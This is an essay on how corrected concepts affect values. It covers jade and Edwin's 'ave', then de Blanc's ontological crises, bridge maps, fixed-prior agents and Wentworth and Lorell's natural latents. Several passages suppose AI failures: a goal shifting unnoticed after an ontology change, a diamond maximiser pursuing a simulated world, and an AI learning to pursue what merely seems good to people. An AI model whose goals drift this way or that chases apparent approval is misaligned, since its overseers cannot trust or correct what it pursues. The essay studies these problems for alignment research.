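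LaPorte's most discussed case is jade. According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, he compares Chinese speakers to visitors to Twin Earth. They had long applied their word for jade to nephrite when they encountered jadeite, which looked similar but had a different microstructure. If Putnam were right, they should have refused to call jadeite jade. Instead, after some debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to it. LaPorte holds that they would have been equally right to refuse.

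The history is more complicated than this. Barnes, writing in the Journal of the British Academy, explains that the Chinese word *yu*, usually translated as "jade", traditionally meant beautiful stones worthy of ritual objects and ornaments. Many kinds of rock have counted as *yu*, including jadeite, which was imported from Burma after 1784. If *yu* never named a single hidden nature, its extension to jadeite doesn't refute a theory about words that do. The English word comes from a Spanish name for a stone that the conquerors of Mexico saw people using as medicine, and that stone was jadeite, so even a causal theorist would have to decide which samples count. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, adds that "jade" was used like a natural-kind word until the 1860s, and argues that open texture doesn't adequately explain what happened to it afterwards.

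LaPorte's comparison of topaz with ruby is better evidence. "Topaz" once meant only a yellow stone, and when blue stones with basically the same composition turned up, people called them topaz too. Ruby is a red form of the mineral corundum, but people call blue corundum sapphire. Much the same kind of chemical knowledge led people to extend one word and not the other, and it would be odd to accuse jewellers of a mistake in either case. A causal theorist can reply that "ruby" always named a colour variety rather than a mineral. That may be true, but speakers made it true by how they used the word, and the chemistry of corundum didn't require it.

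A review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the same inconsistency in other cases. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but nobody has asked the public to stop using "jade" for two different minerals. The reviewer agrees with LaPorte that people don't follow a consistent policy, and doubts that they always have a reason to make their words match science.

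### Birds and aeroplanes

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described islanders whose decision about such a question depends on an accident. Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) retells the story with an islander called Edwin. On Edwin's isolated island, all birds fly and nothing else does. He calls every bird an "ave", and he believes both that everything that flies is an ave and that every ave is a living thing. Both beliefs are true of everything on the island, so he has never had a reason to ask which matters more to the word's meaning.

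Then an aeroplane arrives. If Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. If he first sees it on the ground, he takes it for a lifeless object and doesn't call it an ave. When it takes off, he concludes that some flying things are not aves. Either way he gives up one of his two beliefs and keeps the other, and the result is stable. He doesn't think the meaning of his word has changed. In the first case he believes that "ave" always meant flying thing, and in the second that it always meant bird.

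By the end of both histories, Edwin may know the same facts about aeroplanes, including how they fly, what they are made of and that they are not alive. Nothing he could learn by taking one apart would show that he should have used the word the other way. His classification is *path-dependent*, meaning that it depends on both the facts and the order in which he learned them.

Something like this happened in zoology. Around 1820 naturalists named a zebra in Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only later that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have followed Grant's zebra southwards as it gradually changed, and "Grant's zebra" would have come to name the whole species. The sentence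 "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true, but in that case it would have been false, because the Zimbabwean zebras don't have striped feet.

The facts about the island, together with Edwin's habits, left him two possible meanings for "ave" out of a great many. He could not have concluded that it meant fish, for example. Jackman calls an outcome *accessible* if it keeps enough of a speaker's firmly held beliefs about a word and no rival outcome keeps significantly more.

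Jackman concludes from such cases that later usage can help determine what a word meant earlier. On this view, in the history where Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky, "ave" meant flying thing all along. Jackman compares this to a prediction, whose truth also depends on what happens later. Many people will find it hard to accept that what naturalists did in 1823 affected what someone meant in 1820. But even if Jackman is right, his theory can't help Edwin choose, because whichever accessible meaning the islanders end up with would count as correct.

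### The causal theorist's reply

*Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) gives the best reply to the qua problem. Being a cat explains why an animal has whiskers, hunts and looks the way it does, but having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat. Being a mammal explains far fewer of these features. Reinikainen calls a property *super-explanatory* if it explains the vast majority of the properties that a speaker readily perceives in the sample, and he argues that a word refers to the kind with that property. The speaker doesn't have to think of a description. To name mammals or animals in general, she would point to varied samples, and being a cat couldn't explain the features they share.

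This reply also gives reason to doubt that some of the supposed decisions were decisions. Atomic number explains nearly everything that people had noticed about lead, so Soddy was right that Radium G was lead. Being a bird explains the feathers, beaks and eggs that Edwin had observed, while being a flying thing explains almost none of them. On this view "ave" meant bird, and Edwin was mistaken to call the aeroplane an "ave", though the mistake was natural if he first saw it in the sky.

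Schloeder objects that if the old meaning of "lead" had already settled the matter, chemists who cared about the facts should have looked into it, which they did not, and that choosing Russell's terminology would have made a true sentence false for convenience. This objection is weaker than it looks, because changing what "lead" means would change which sentences are true without changing the metal, and chemists can redefine a word without ignoring a fact. Their failure to look into the old meaning shows that it didn't matter to them, but it could still have settled the matter. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, by Hanoch Ben-Yami, makes the related complaint that Waismann doesn't adequately separate what a word leaves open from what its users can't know.

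Reinikainen's proposal is therefore a serious answer for cats and perhaps for lead, but he applies it only to some words for observable natural kinds, and he admits that it doesn't explain why "cat" names whole cats instead of stretches of their lives. In Edwin's case it also assumes that "ave" was a word for a natural kind. A stranger on the island couldn't have told whether "ave" was like "bird", which names a natural kind, or like "flyer", which applies to anything that flies. Kripke, too, allowed that if the samples of gold had turned out not to be of one kind, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold or dropped the word.

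### When a value uses the word

Chemists lost very little by choosing one use of "lead" over another, because they could describe every isotope either way. Edwin could likewise use one word for birds and another for flying things. A second word helps less when the first has been used to express a value. Suppose the islanders have a rule that nobody may break up an ave, and somebody wants to dismantle an abandoned aeroplane for its metal. The rule forbids this if the islanders first met aeroplanes in the air, and permits it if they first met them on the ground. With two words they could state both versions of the rule, but they would still have to choose which one to follow.

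They might ask why they had the rule. If they protected aves because aves can suffer, they may dismantle the aeroplane in either history, whatever they call it. If they revered flight itself, they should probably leave it alone. But if they had grown up with the rule and never asked what it was for, the order in which they met aeroplanes may decide whether they dismantle it. They are unlikely to notice this, because in both histories they will believe they are applying the rule they always had.

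Field's treatment of "mass" suggests a way to use a value when a word in it has several successors. If every successor ranks one outcome above another, the person can act on that ranking without choosing a successor. For example, both readings of the islanders' rule forbid breaking up a gull and permit breaking up a rock. They conflict only over things that fly but aren't birds, such as aeroplanes and bats, and over birds that can't fly.

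The causal theory could shrink this area of conflict by showing that a word had a single referent all along, but it would not automatically determine what anyone should value. Somebody who drinks water because it quenches thirst would have no reason to refuse the liquid on Twin Earth if it quenched thirst equally well, whatever its correct name. Somebody who buys a gold ring usually wants real gold, and would feel cheated by a perfect imitation. What she values depends on what the metal is made of, so a chemical test can show whether she got what she wanted. A jade collector may be like either of them. Given Damour's analysis, she should look for nephrite if she wants the mineral that ancient Chinese carvers used, but she can go on buying jadeite if she loves a deep green stone that takes a high polish.

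## Translating a utility function into a new world model

A jade collector who hears about Damour's analysis can ask herself why she collects jade and decide what to buy from now on. An AI that plans by maximising expected utility needs a procedure for adapting its values. Its designers defined its utility function over the states of its first world model, so it can't compare plans in a new model until the new states have utilities too. De Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis.

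De Blanc prefers that designers write the utility function for a simple model they understand and give the agent a systematic way to translate it into better models. An agent that never changed its ontology would avoid the problem, but he points out that it wouldn't be very powerful.

### Matching new states to old ones

De Blanc's method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states, actions and observations. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then makes an observation, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model consists of one table *T*ˣ for each action *x* and one table *A* for observations. Each column of *T*ˣ lists the probabilities of the next state given one starting state. Each column of *A* lists the probabilities of the observations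 in one state.

Call the old model *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. De Blanc looks for a *bridge map* φ, a function that assigns to each state of the new model a state, or a probability distribution over states, of the old one. This direction may seem backwards, but the agent already has utilities for the old states. To evaluate a new state *s*, it finds the old states *t* that φ matches with *s* and averages their utilities:

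$$U'(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

For example, if φ matches *s* to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, then *s* is worth 7. Mathematicians write the new utility function as *U*∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then *U*".

Many bridge maps are possible, so de Blanc sets requirements for choosing φ. The choice should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

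To apply these requirements, he adds a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He then asks how well each model can simulate the other. The agent uses φ to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and uses φ⁻¹ to translate the result back. The translated result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree.

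De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *P* is the true distribution and *Q* an approximation to it, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero if *P* and *Q* are the same, and it grows as *Q* gives less probability to things that *P* makes likely. If a coin is fair and someone thinks it lands heads 75% of the time, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. If he thinks it can never land tails, the divergence is infinite. For two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

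$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x \| \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \| A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x \| \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \| A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms. This is apparently a misprint, because the extra maps would give the tables the wrong dimensions, and his explanation in words matches the form shown here.

In the forum discussion of jimrandomh's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which isn't symmetric. If the coin really lands heads 75% of the time and someone thinks it is fair, the divergence is 0.19 bits instead of 0.21. De Blanc uses this order because he treats each model's own tables as the truth and the translated ones as approximations. But he doesn't explain why the agent should use this measure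 at all, and a different measure might favour a different map. Another reader thought it was premature to look for a specific algorithm while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four places are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers the corridor has five places.

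The best bridge map de Blanc's program found matches the new places with the old ones with these probabilities:

| New place | Old left end | Old second place | Old third place | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end corresponds to the old end on the same side, and the places next to the ends also have clear counterparts. The new middle place matches the two old middle places with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

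The models can't simulate each other perfectly, because crossing the old corridor takes three moves and crossing the new one takes four. For example, an agent that moves right from the second of the five places will certainly reach the third. If it uses the old model to predict this move, it gives the third place a probability of 0.283 and the fourth place 0.715.

This error doesn't affect the agent's goal, which is about an end that it can recognise by sight. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four old places, with utilities (0, 0, 1, 0). De Blanc's map would give new utilities of (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent would prefer the fourth place and value the third about half as much. This is reasonable if the point was to stand one step from the right end, but wrong if it was to stand two steps from the left end. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the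 agent never had to distinguish them.

De Blanc's program searched by *hill climbing*, starting from random maps and making small changes as long as they improved the total. Such a search can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where no small change helps although some very different map would be better. The program found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. An agent that ran the search only once might have ended up with a different map, and perhaps a different goal, from the same two models. A more thorough search would solve this problem for a short corridor, but probably not for a realistic model of the world.

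### A switch with two equally good maps

A more thorough search wouldn't help if two maps were tied for best. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in a locked room. The agent can't see the lamp, and the switch looks the same whether the lamp is on or off. The agent can leave the switch alone or press it, which turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The old model has the states *on* and *off*, with utilities (1, 0). The agent then learns a new model from scratch, with two states *C* and *D* that behave in the same way:

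$$T^{leave} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^{press} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One bridge map matches *C* with *on* and *D* with *off*. Each model then simulates the other perfectly, and the total divergence is zero. The total is also zero if *C* matches *off* and *D* matches *on*, because pressing the switch still takes the agent from either state to the other, not pressing it still changes nothing, and both states still look alike.

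The two maps produce opposite goals. The first makes *C* worth 1 and *D* worth 0, and the swapped map reverses these values. Matching each new state equally with *on* and *off* is not a workable compromise, because both states would then be worth one half and the agent wouldn't care what happened to the lamp. The total divergence would also rise from zero to 8 bits.

The tie follows from de Blanc's requirement that the names of states should not matter, since *C* and *D* differ only in name. The agent could break the tie if it remembered that the lamp was on at noon and the new model implied that the switch was in state *C* at noon, because *C* would then have to be *on*. But de Blanc's formula compares only how the two models behave, so it doesn't use this fact about the lamp's history. Someone would have to add a term for what each model implies about the world's current state.

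The switch is a deliberately simple example, and exact ties are probably rare in richer models. Even if the two ends of the corridor looked the same, the agent could tell them apart, because moving left has no effect at the left end. A real lamp uses electricity and warms the room, and the tie would disappear if the agent could measure either. The remaining ties would involve differences that the agent can't detect by looking or acting. People care about some of these differences, such as whether Wentworth's plaque was still on board when the rocket left.

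### When the evidence comes with a map

Critics of de Blanc's method have pointed out that agents seldom need to search for a bridge map. Evidence that makes someone adopt a new ontology usually also shows how it is related to the old one. For example, special relativity did more than rule out speeds above the speed of light *c*. It also included a new rule for combining two velocities *u* and *v* in the same direction:

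$$w = \frac{u + v}{1 + uv/c^2}$$

At everyday speeds *uv*/*c*² is almost zero, so the rule gives nearly the same result as the old one, which was to add *u* and *v*. Physicists who learned the theory could see at once which new quantities replaced which old ones. Likewise, an agent that discovered the fifth place by walking along the corridor and marking the floor would know where the extra place was.

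This seems right in most cases where a new theory explains why the old one worked. But the evidence may support more than one map from the old concepts to the new ones. Suppose an AI wants people to have as much pleasure as possible over time, and then learns about relativity. If someone travels at three-fifths of the speed of light for ten years by clocks on Earth, she ages only eight years. "Time" in the AI's old goal could correspond to time on Earth or to the traveller's own time. If the AI uses Earth time, it may credit her with ten happy years and count no loss from the trip. If it uses her own time, she loses two years of pleasure compared with staying at home. Relativity shows how the two times are related, but not which one the AI should care about, just as it didn't show which mass Newton meant.

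The evidence may also supply a map that leaves the agent indifferent between all plans. Once the AI in Tegmark's example knows that there are no souls to send to heaven, every state of its new model corresponds to an old state in which none get there, so *U*∘φ gives every state the same number. De Blanc's search might instead match souls with something that plays a similar role in the new model, such as a person's memory and character. The AI would then still have a goal, but the goal would come from how it searched for a map, since the evidence alone gave it no reason to care about memory and character.

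The critics' other point is that even a correct bridge map doesn't determine the new utility function. Suppose an agent's world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and a position's utility is its number. The agent then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, so the line has positions 0 to 99. There is no doubt about the bridge map, since positions 40 to 49 make up the old position 4, and so on. With *U*∘φ all ten of them are worth 4, and the utilities form a staircase. But a straight line also fits the old utilities, if fitting means that the ten new positions average out to the value of the old one:

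| New position | Staircase | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 3.55 |
| 49 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 50 | 5 | 4.55 |
| 90 | 9 | 8.55 |
| 99 | 9 | 9.45 |

The straight line is (*x* − 4.5)/10. The simpler rule *x*/10 would lead to the same decisions, since it only adds 0.45 to every utility.

An agent with the staircase would stop at position 90, while an agent with the straight line would go on to 99. Most people would probably choose the straight line, because they imagine the agent wanted to get as far along as it could. But the old positions could instead be ten hotel rooms, each nicer than the last, and the agent could have discovered that each room has ten floor tiles. The staircase would then be better, because a guest doesn't get a nicer room by standing on a different tile. The old utilities and the bridge map are the same in both cases. A third function, whose utilities fall from 9.45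 at position 90 to 8.55 at position 99 and fall in the same way within each of the other groups of ten, would also have the right averages.

A defender of de Blanc could reply that φ may use probabilities. If φ matches position 47 with the old position 4 with probability 0.3 and with the old position 5 with probability 0.7, then position 47 is worth 4.7, and the staircase becomes a slope. But position 47 definitely lies inside the old position 4, so the probabilities wouldn't express uncertainty about where the agent is. Using them would only build a preference for smooth utilities into the map. The agent can't get such a *meta-preference*, a preference about how to extend its own values, from learning that there are a hundred positions.

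Someone who watched the agent walk from position 0 to position 89 couldn't tell whether its utility function was the staircase or the straight line. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises warns that a change in an AI's goals could likewise go undetected until something goes wrong.

### Agents that never abandon their ontology

Another objection is that an ideal agent would never have an ontological crisis. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a fixed *prior*, a list of hypotheses about the world with a probability for each. Learning changes the probabilities but never adds a hypothesis. If the designers defined the utility function over every hypothesis on the list, it will apply whatever the agent observes.

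An AI's list of hypotheses may not include the true one. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Every hypothesis on its list describes a world made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the AI observes radioactivity and quantum effects, none of the simple hypotheses will fit, and it may become more and more confused. But if the list is long enough, it may find a strange hypothesis that predicts everything correctly, for example that it is observing a simulation running on an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms.

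The utility function still applies to this hypothesis, but it counts diamonds in the imagined world that contains the computer. The AI would try to affect that world, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours. It hasn't had an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but it still won't produce the diamonds its programmers wanted. Even if they had put nuclear physics on the list, they would have had to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

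So even with a fixed prior, the utility function still has to be translated, but the designers have to do it in advance. De Blanc similarly suggests that, in practice, designers might give an agent a family of possible ontologies, write the utility function for one they understand, and have it automatically translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. This would still require a good bridge map for each ontology. The objection also assumes that designers write down the agent's hypotheses and utility function themselves. If an AI learns its concepts from data, as neural networks do, there may be no original ontology in which anyone wrote down its goal.

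### Concepts that another model must contain

One could try to state a value in concepts that will survive a correction, instead of repairing the value afterwards. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure that a latent variable in her own model also exists in another person's, even if she knows very little about the other model.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with a drawing game. One artist draws random green and purple lines. She copies only the green ones onto a second sheet and gives it to a friend, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are all the two pictures have in common. Anyone can identify them from either picture, and someone who already knows them can learn nothing more about one picture by looking at the other.

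Wentworth and Lorell turn these two facts into conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable.

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A thermometer in any small region shows the temperature of the whole gas. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in a distant region.

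Now suppose that Alice and Bob have different models but make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Bob's latent variable Λ_B, which may be very complicated, meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ_A is a natural latent, then some function *f* exists such that

$$\Lambda_A = f(\Lambda_B)$$

Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of Alice's. By redundancy, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain all the information in Λ_A, so they share that information. By mediation, Λ_B accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the information in Λ_A, though it may contain much more.

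They also prove the converse. If Alice's variable meets the mediation condition and she wants this guarantee for any mediating variable Bob might use, her variable must be a natural latent. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable would have to be a function of *X*₂ as well, and being a function of each one separately is the redundancy condition.

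### An example with coins

Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, so it is important that the theorem still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors by *entropy*, the average uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit before anyone looks at it. If a variable can be worked out from *X*₁ or from *X*₂ with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty, and the other person's variable falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, then someone who knows the other person's variable will have at most

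$$\varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

bits of uncertainty about the first one.

In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She will usually get the same answer both times. If she has seen only the second set of flips, her average uncertainty about the winner in the first set is 0.058 bits. This is about what one would expect, because the winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. In those cases, Carol is uncertain by up to one bit.

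The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly and ε_med is 0. With ε_red at 0.058, anyone who knows the bias will be uncertain about the winner by at most about 0.12 bits on average. Bob may not use the idea of bias at all. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a similar case with a die, in which Bob's model is a big, messy neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network such that the two sets of rolls are independent given that activity, she can conclude that it encodes the die's bias, whatever else it encodes.

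In Carol's case, the winning side is not a natural latent because it doesn't meet the mediation condition. If she knows only that heads won the first set, she can still learn more about the second set by checking whether heads won by 20 flips or by 600. The bias is approximately a natural latent, since either set of flips reveals it fairly precisely.

Some parts of the world have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of just three flips of a biased coin. The flips are independent once the bias is known, but a single flip isn't enough to work out the bias, and no other variable meets both conditions. The switch and the hidden lamp are an even clearer case. The agent observes the same thing whether the lamp is on or off, so it can't work out the lamp's state. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a new model will preserve the difference between *on* and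 *off*.

### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts of the world. A concept correction often happens because an old model made wrong predictions, so the old and new models' predictions will differ somewhere, though they may match elsewhere. Newton's physics predicts the motion of a thrown ball about as well as Einstein's does, and the theorem covers the part of the world in which the old theory succeeded. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive future theories, but a scientist usually can't be certain which of her theory's predictions will hold up.

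Approximate agreement between the two models is not enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a cable that carries a million bits. One engineer is almost certain that the cable's output is a perfect copy of its input, and another is almost certain that the output is pure noise. Each allows about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the other is right. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny compared with a million. But the first engineer has an approximate natural latent that contains the whole million-bit message, while the second engineer's contains nothing, because she thinks the output is unrelated to the input.

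This may not be a defect. The two engineers have very different views of the cable, which the measure of 50 bits doesn't reflect. Scientists sometimes change their whole picture of a subject after reading one short paper with a decisive experiment, and it would be strange if their concepts never changed. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes a way to construct latent variables that limits the disagreement, though the limit gets weaker as the number of variables grows. The example is still bad news for someone who hopes to protect a value from correction, because a fairly small amount of evidence can be enough to remove a concept from her model.

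A change in the world can have the same effect even if the old model contained no errors. When a gas freezes into a solid block, its temperature and pressure no longer fully summarise what its parts have in common. The summary also needs the block's position and orientation, because anyone who sees where one piece is and which way it faces can work out where the others are.

### Values that natural latents might protect

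If Wentworth and Lorell are right, de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal is one of the easier cases, because a quantum model that correctly explains how distant parts of the gas are related must contain the information in the old concept of temperature. This holds whether or not the model represents atoms.

The general properties of dogs are plausibly a natural latent over large groups of dogs. You can't learn them from a single dog, because it might have three legs, but two random groups of a thousand dogs would give you nearly the same picture. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests that laws also meet the redundancy condition, because an outsider could learn them from any large group of police officers and judges who enforce them consistently. People could change their laws, but they would have to change the behaviour of many others, not just their own interpretation of it. Someone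 who cares about the welfare of dogs or about obeying the law may therefore be using concepts that a very different mind would also have.

There is some evidence that many ordinary words are like this. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte pictures into those with a dog and those without, yet people usually understand what "dog" means after someone has pointed out between one and five dogs. They must already have only a few candidate concepts in mind, and other people must have nearly the same ones, even though they have seen different dogs. This is a good argument that humans share concepts, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since people may share concepts because they have similar brains. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that researchers have found concepts humans recognise inside neural networks. That is some evidence that AI shares our concepts, though these networks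 learned largely from what humans wrote and photographed.

The conditions are harder to meet for many of the things people care about most. Someone's face, voice and choices usually give partial evidence of how happy she is. But she can smile while she is miserable, and then none of these is enough to determine how she feels. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining.

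The concept of a person has a similar problem in borderline cases. Almost any evidence is enough to show that a healthy adult is a person, such as her DNA, her conversation or her ability to recognise friends. An embryo has human DNA but can't talk or recognise anyone, so different kinds of evidence support different answers. The redundancy condition therefore fails in exactly the cases where the woman who learned embryology needed help.

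*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that most everyday concepts are more complicated than a single natural latent. It describes a plan to build concepts such as "car" and "tree" out of several natural latents, with different conditions for each, and to prove similar theorems about the results. Until that is done, the theorem directly covers few of the concepts in which people state their values.

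Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the old concept can be recovered from the new model. In the hotel, the room number is a function of the tile number, so a guest who knows which tile he is on can work out which room he is in. But that doesn't tell him whether some tiles in a room are better than others. If Alice's utility depends only on Λ_A, Bob can calculate it as *U*(*f*(Λ_B)). But if his model contains distinctions that hers lacked, we can't tell from her old utility function whether she would care about them.

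Bob also has no reason to adopt Alice's utility function just because he can calculate it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* notes that an AI meant to pursue human goals would have to connect its own goals to the human concept, not merely track it as something humans use. Someone has to make that connection, and it can go wrong. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observes that even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" may be one too. An AI that understood people well would have both concepts. If its designers trained it on examples that people had judged to be good, some of which only seemed good, it might learn to pursue whatever seems good to people.

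## Whether corrected facts fix values, narrow them or leave them open

Two agents can have the same utilities for ten positions on a line, learn that each position is really ten smaller ones, and reasonably end up with different goals. By contrast, someone who valued heat has almost nothing left to decide once physicists have explained what heat is. So "values depend on facts" can mean several things, and only some of those meanings support the claim that reality corrects values.

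Take all the versions of a person's old value that someone could state in her new world model, and call this set *C*. Call *S* the versions that she could still reasonably adopt once she knows all the facts. Her value may then depend on the facts with any of three strengths:

- *Sensitivity*: a new fact changes the value. She can't go on exactly as before, but *S* may be any size.
- *Constraint*: the facts rule out some versions, so *S* is smaller than *C*.
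- *Determination*: the facts leave exactly one version, so *S* has one member.

When an aeroplane arrived, the islanders had to decide what their rule against breaking up an ave covered. What they knew narrowed the options, since nobody could take the rule to protect fish, but it didn't settle whether the rule protected birds or flying things.

Facts can also affect how a value applies without changing the value. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. A rule to feed the hungry mentions hunger, so people must do more to follow it after a bad harvest. A rule to keep promises applies only among creatures that can make them. People can learn about the harvest, or about which animals make promises, without changing either rule.

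### What indirect entanglement proves

Yudkowsky's argument about AI says that beliefs are entangled with one another and goals are not. One can object that goals are entangled with beliefs indirectly:

1. Agents state their goals in concepts from their world models.
2. Reality corrects those concepts, because predictions that rely on bad ones fail.
3. When a concept changes, a goal stated in it has to change too.
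4. So reality corrects goals.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar argument. An agent has to state its goals in the terms of some ontology, and it revises that ontology as it becomes more intelligent, so what it wants is not independent of how intelligent it is. The essay opposes the idea that a superintelligence would keep whatever odd goal it picked up in training.

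Some readers doubted that a new ontology changes anyone's goals. Physics students who learn quantum mechanics, about as large a change of ontology as there is, don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex. Others answered that people who stop believing in a creator often do change their goals. Both observations seem right, so step 3 is true of only some goals.

Even where step 3 is true, it establishes only sensitivity, meaning that new facts change the goal. A goal could change with every discovery and still end up almost anywhere. Correcting a belief involves more than changing it. When a geologist tells someone that a pebble can't have come from a certain beach, the facts that refute the old belief also support a particular new one. Correcting a goal in this sense would require determination, meaning that the facts pick out the new goal as well as unsettle the old one.

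It is easier to show that corrected facts narrow values than that they fix them. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of someone who no longer believes that "souls" is a meaningful concept but says he still values people's souls. Most people would call this irrational. If they are right, the correction rules out one version of his value but doesn't determine what he should value instead.

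How much the facts settle probably depends on what determines a concept's boundaries. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* points out that a sufficiently capable AI will find a simple definition of a concept whose boundaries depend on general relativity. But if people ask the AI to cure cancer without bad side effects, what counts as "bad" depends on what they care about, and there may be no short description of it in terms of the AI's other knowledge, however much it knows. The argument from indirect entanglement is therefore stronger for "heat" than for "bad side effect".

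### The argument for underdetermination

The opposite view is that the facts leave several successor values open. Its argument can be put like this:

1. Some corrections leave more than one successor concept.
2. The facts are the same whichever successor a person adopts.
3. Her old value doesn't choose between the successors.
4. Nothing else about her chooses between them.
5. So more than one successor value remains open when she knows all the facts.

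De Blanc's corridor and Newton's mass are fairly clear cases of a corrected concept with more than one successor, and the argument requires only some such cases. A causal theorist of reference will say that these cases are rarer than they look, which may be true for words like "gold".

Evidence often shows how old concepts correspond to new ones, which is an objection to the claim that the facts are neutral. But relativity relates a traveller's time to time on Earth without determining which of them an AI should use to count her pleasure. A moral realist could also object that the facts include facts about what is good, so a complete list of facts would identify the right successor. The argument for neutrality can't refute this. It assumes that "facts" means the kind of thing a science could discover, and facts of that kind do seem neutral.

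The most promising objection is that a person's reasons for caring about a thing will determine which successor concept she should adopt. On this view, she should keep asking why she cares until she reaches a concept with only one natural successor. If she still finds several, she hasn't asked enough. This works for islanders who protected aves because aves can suffer.

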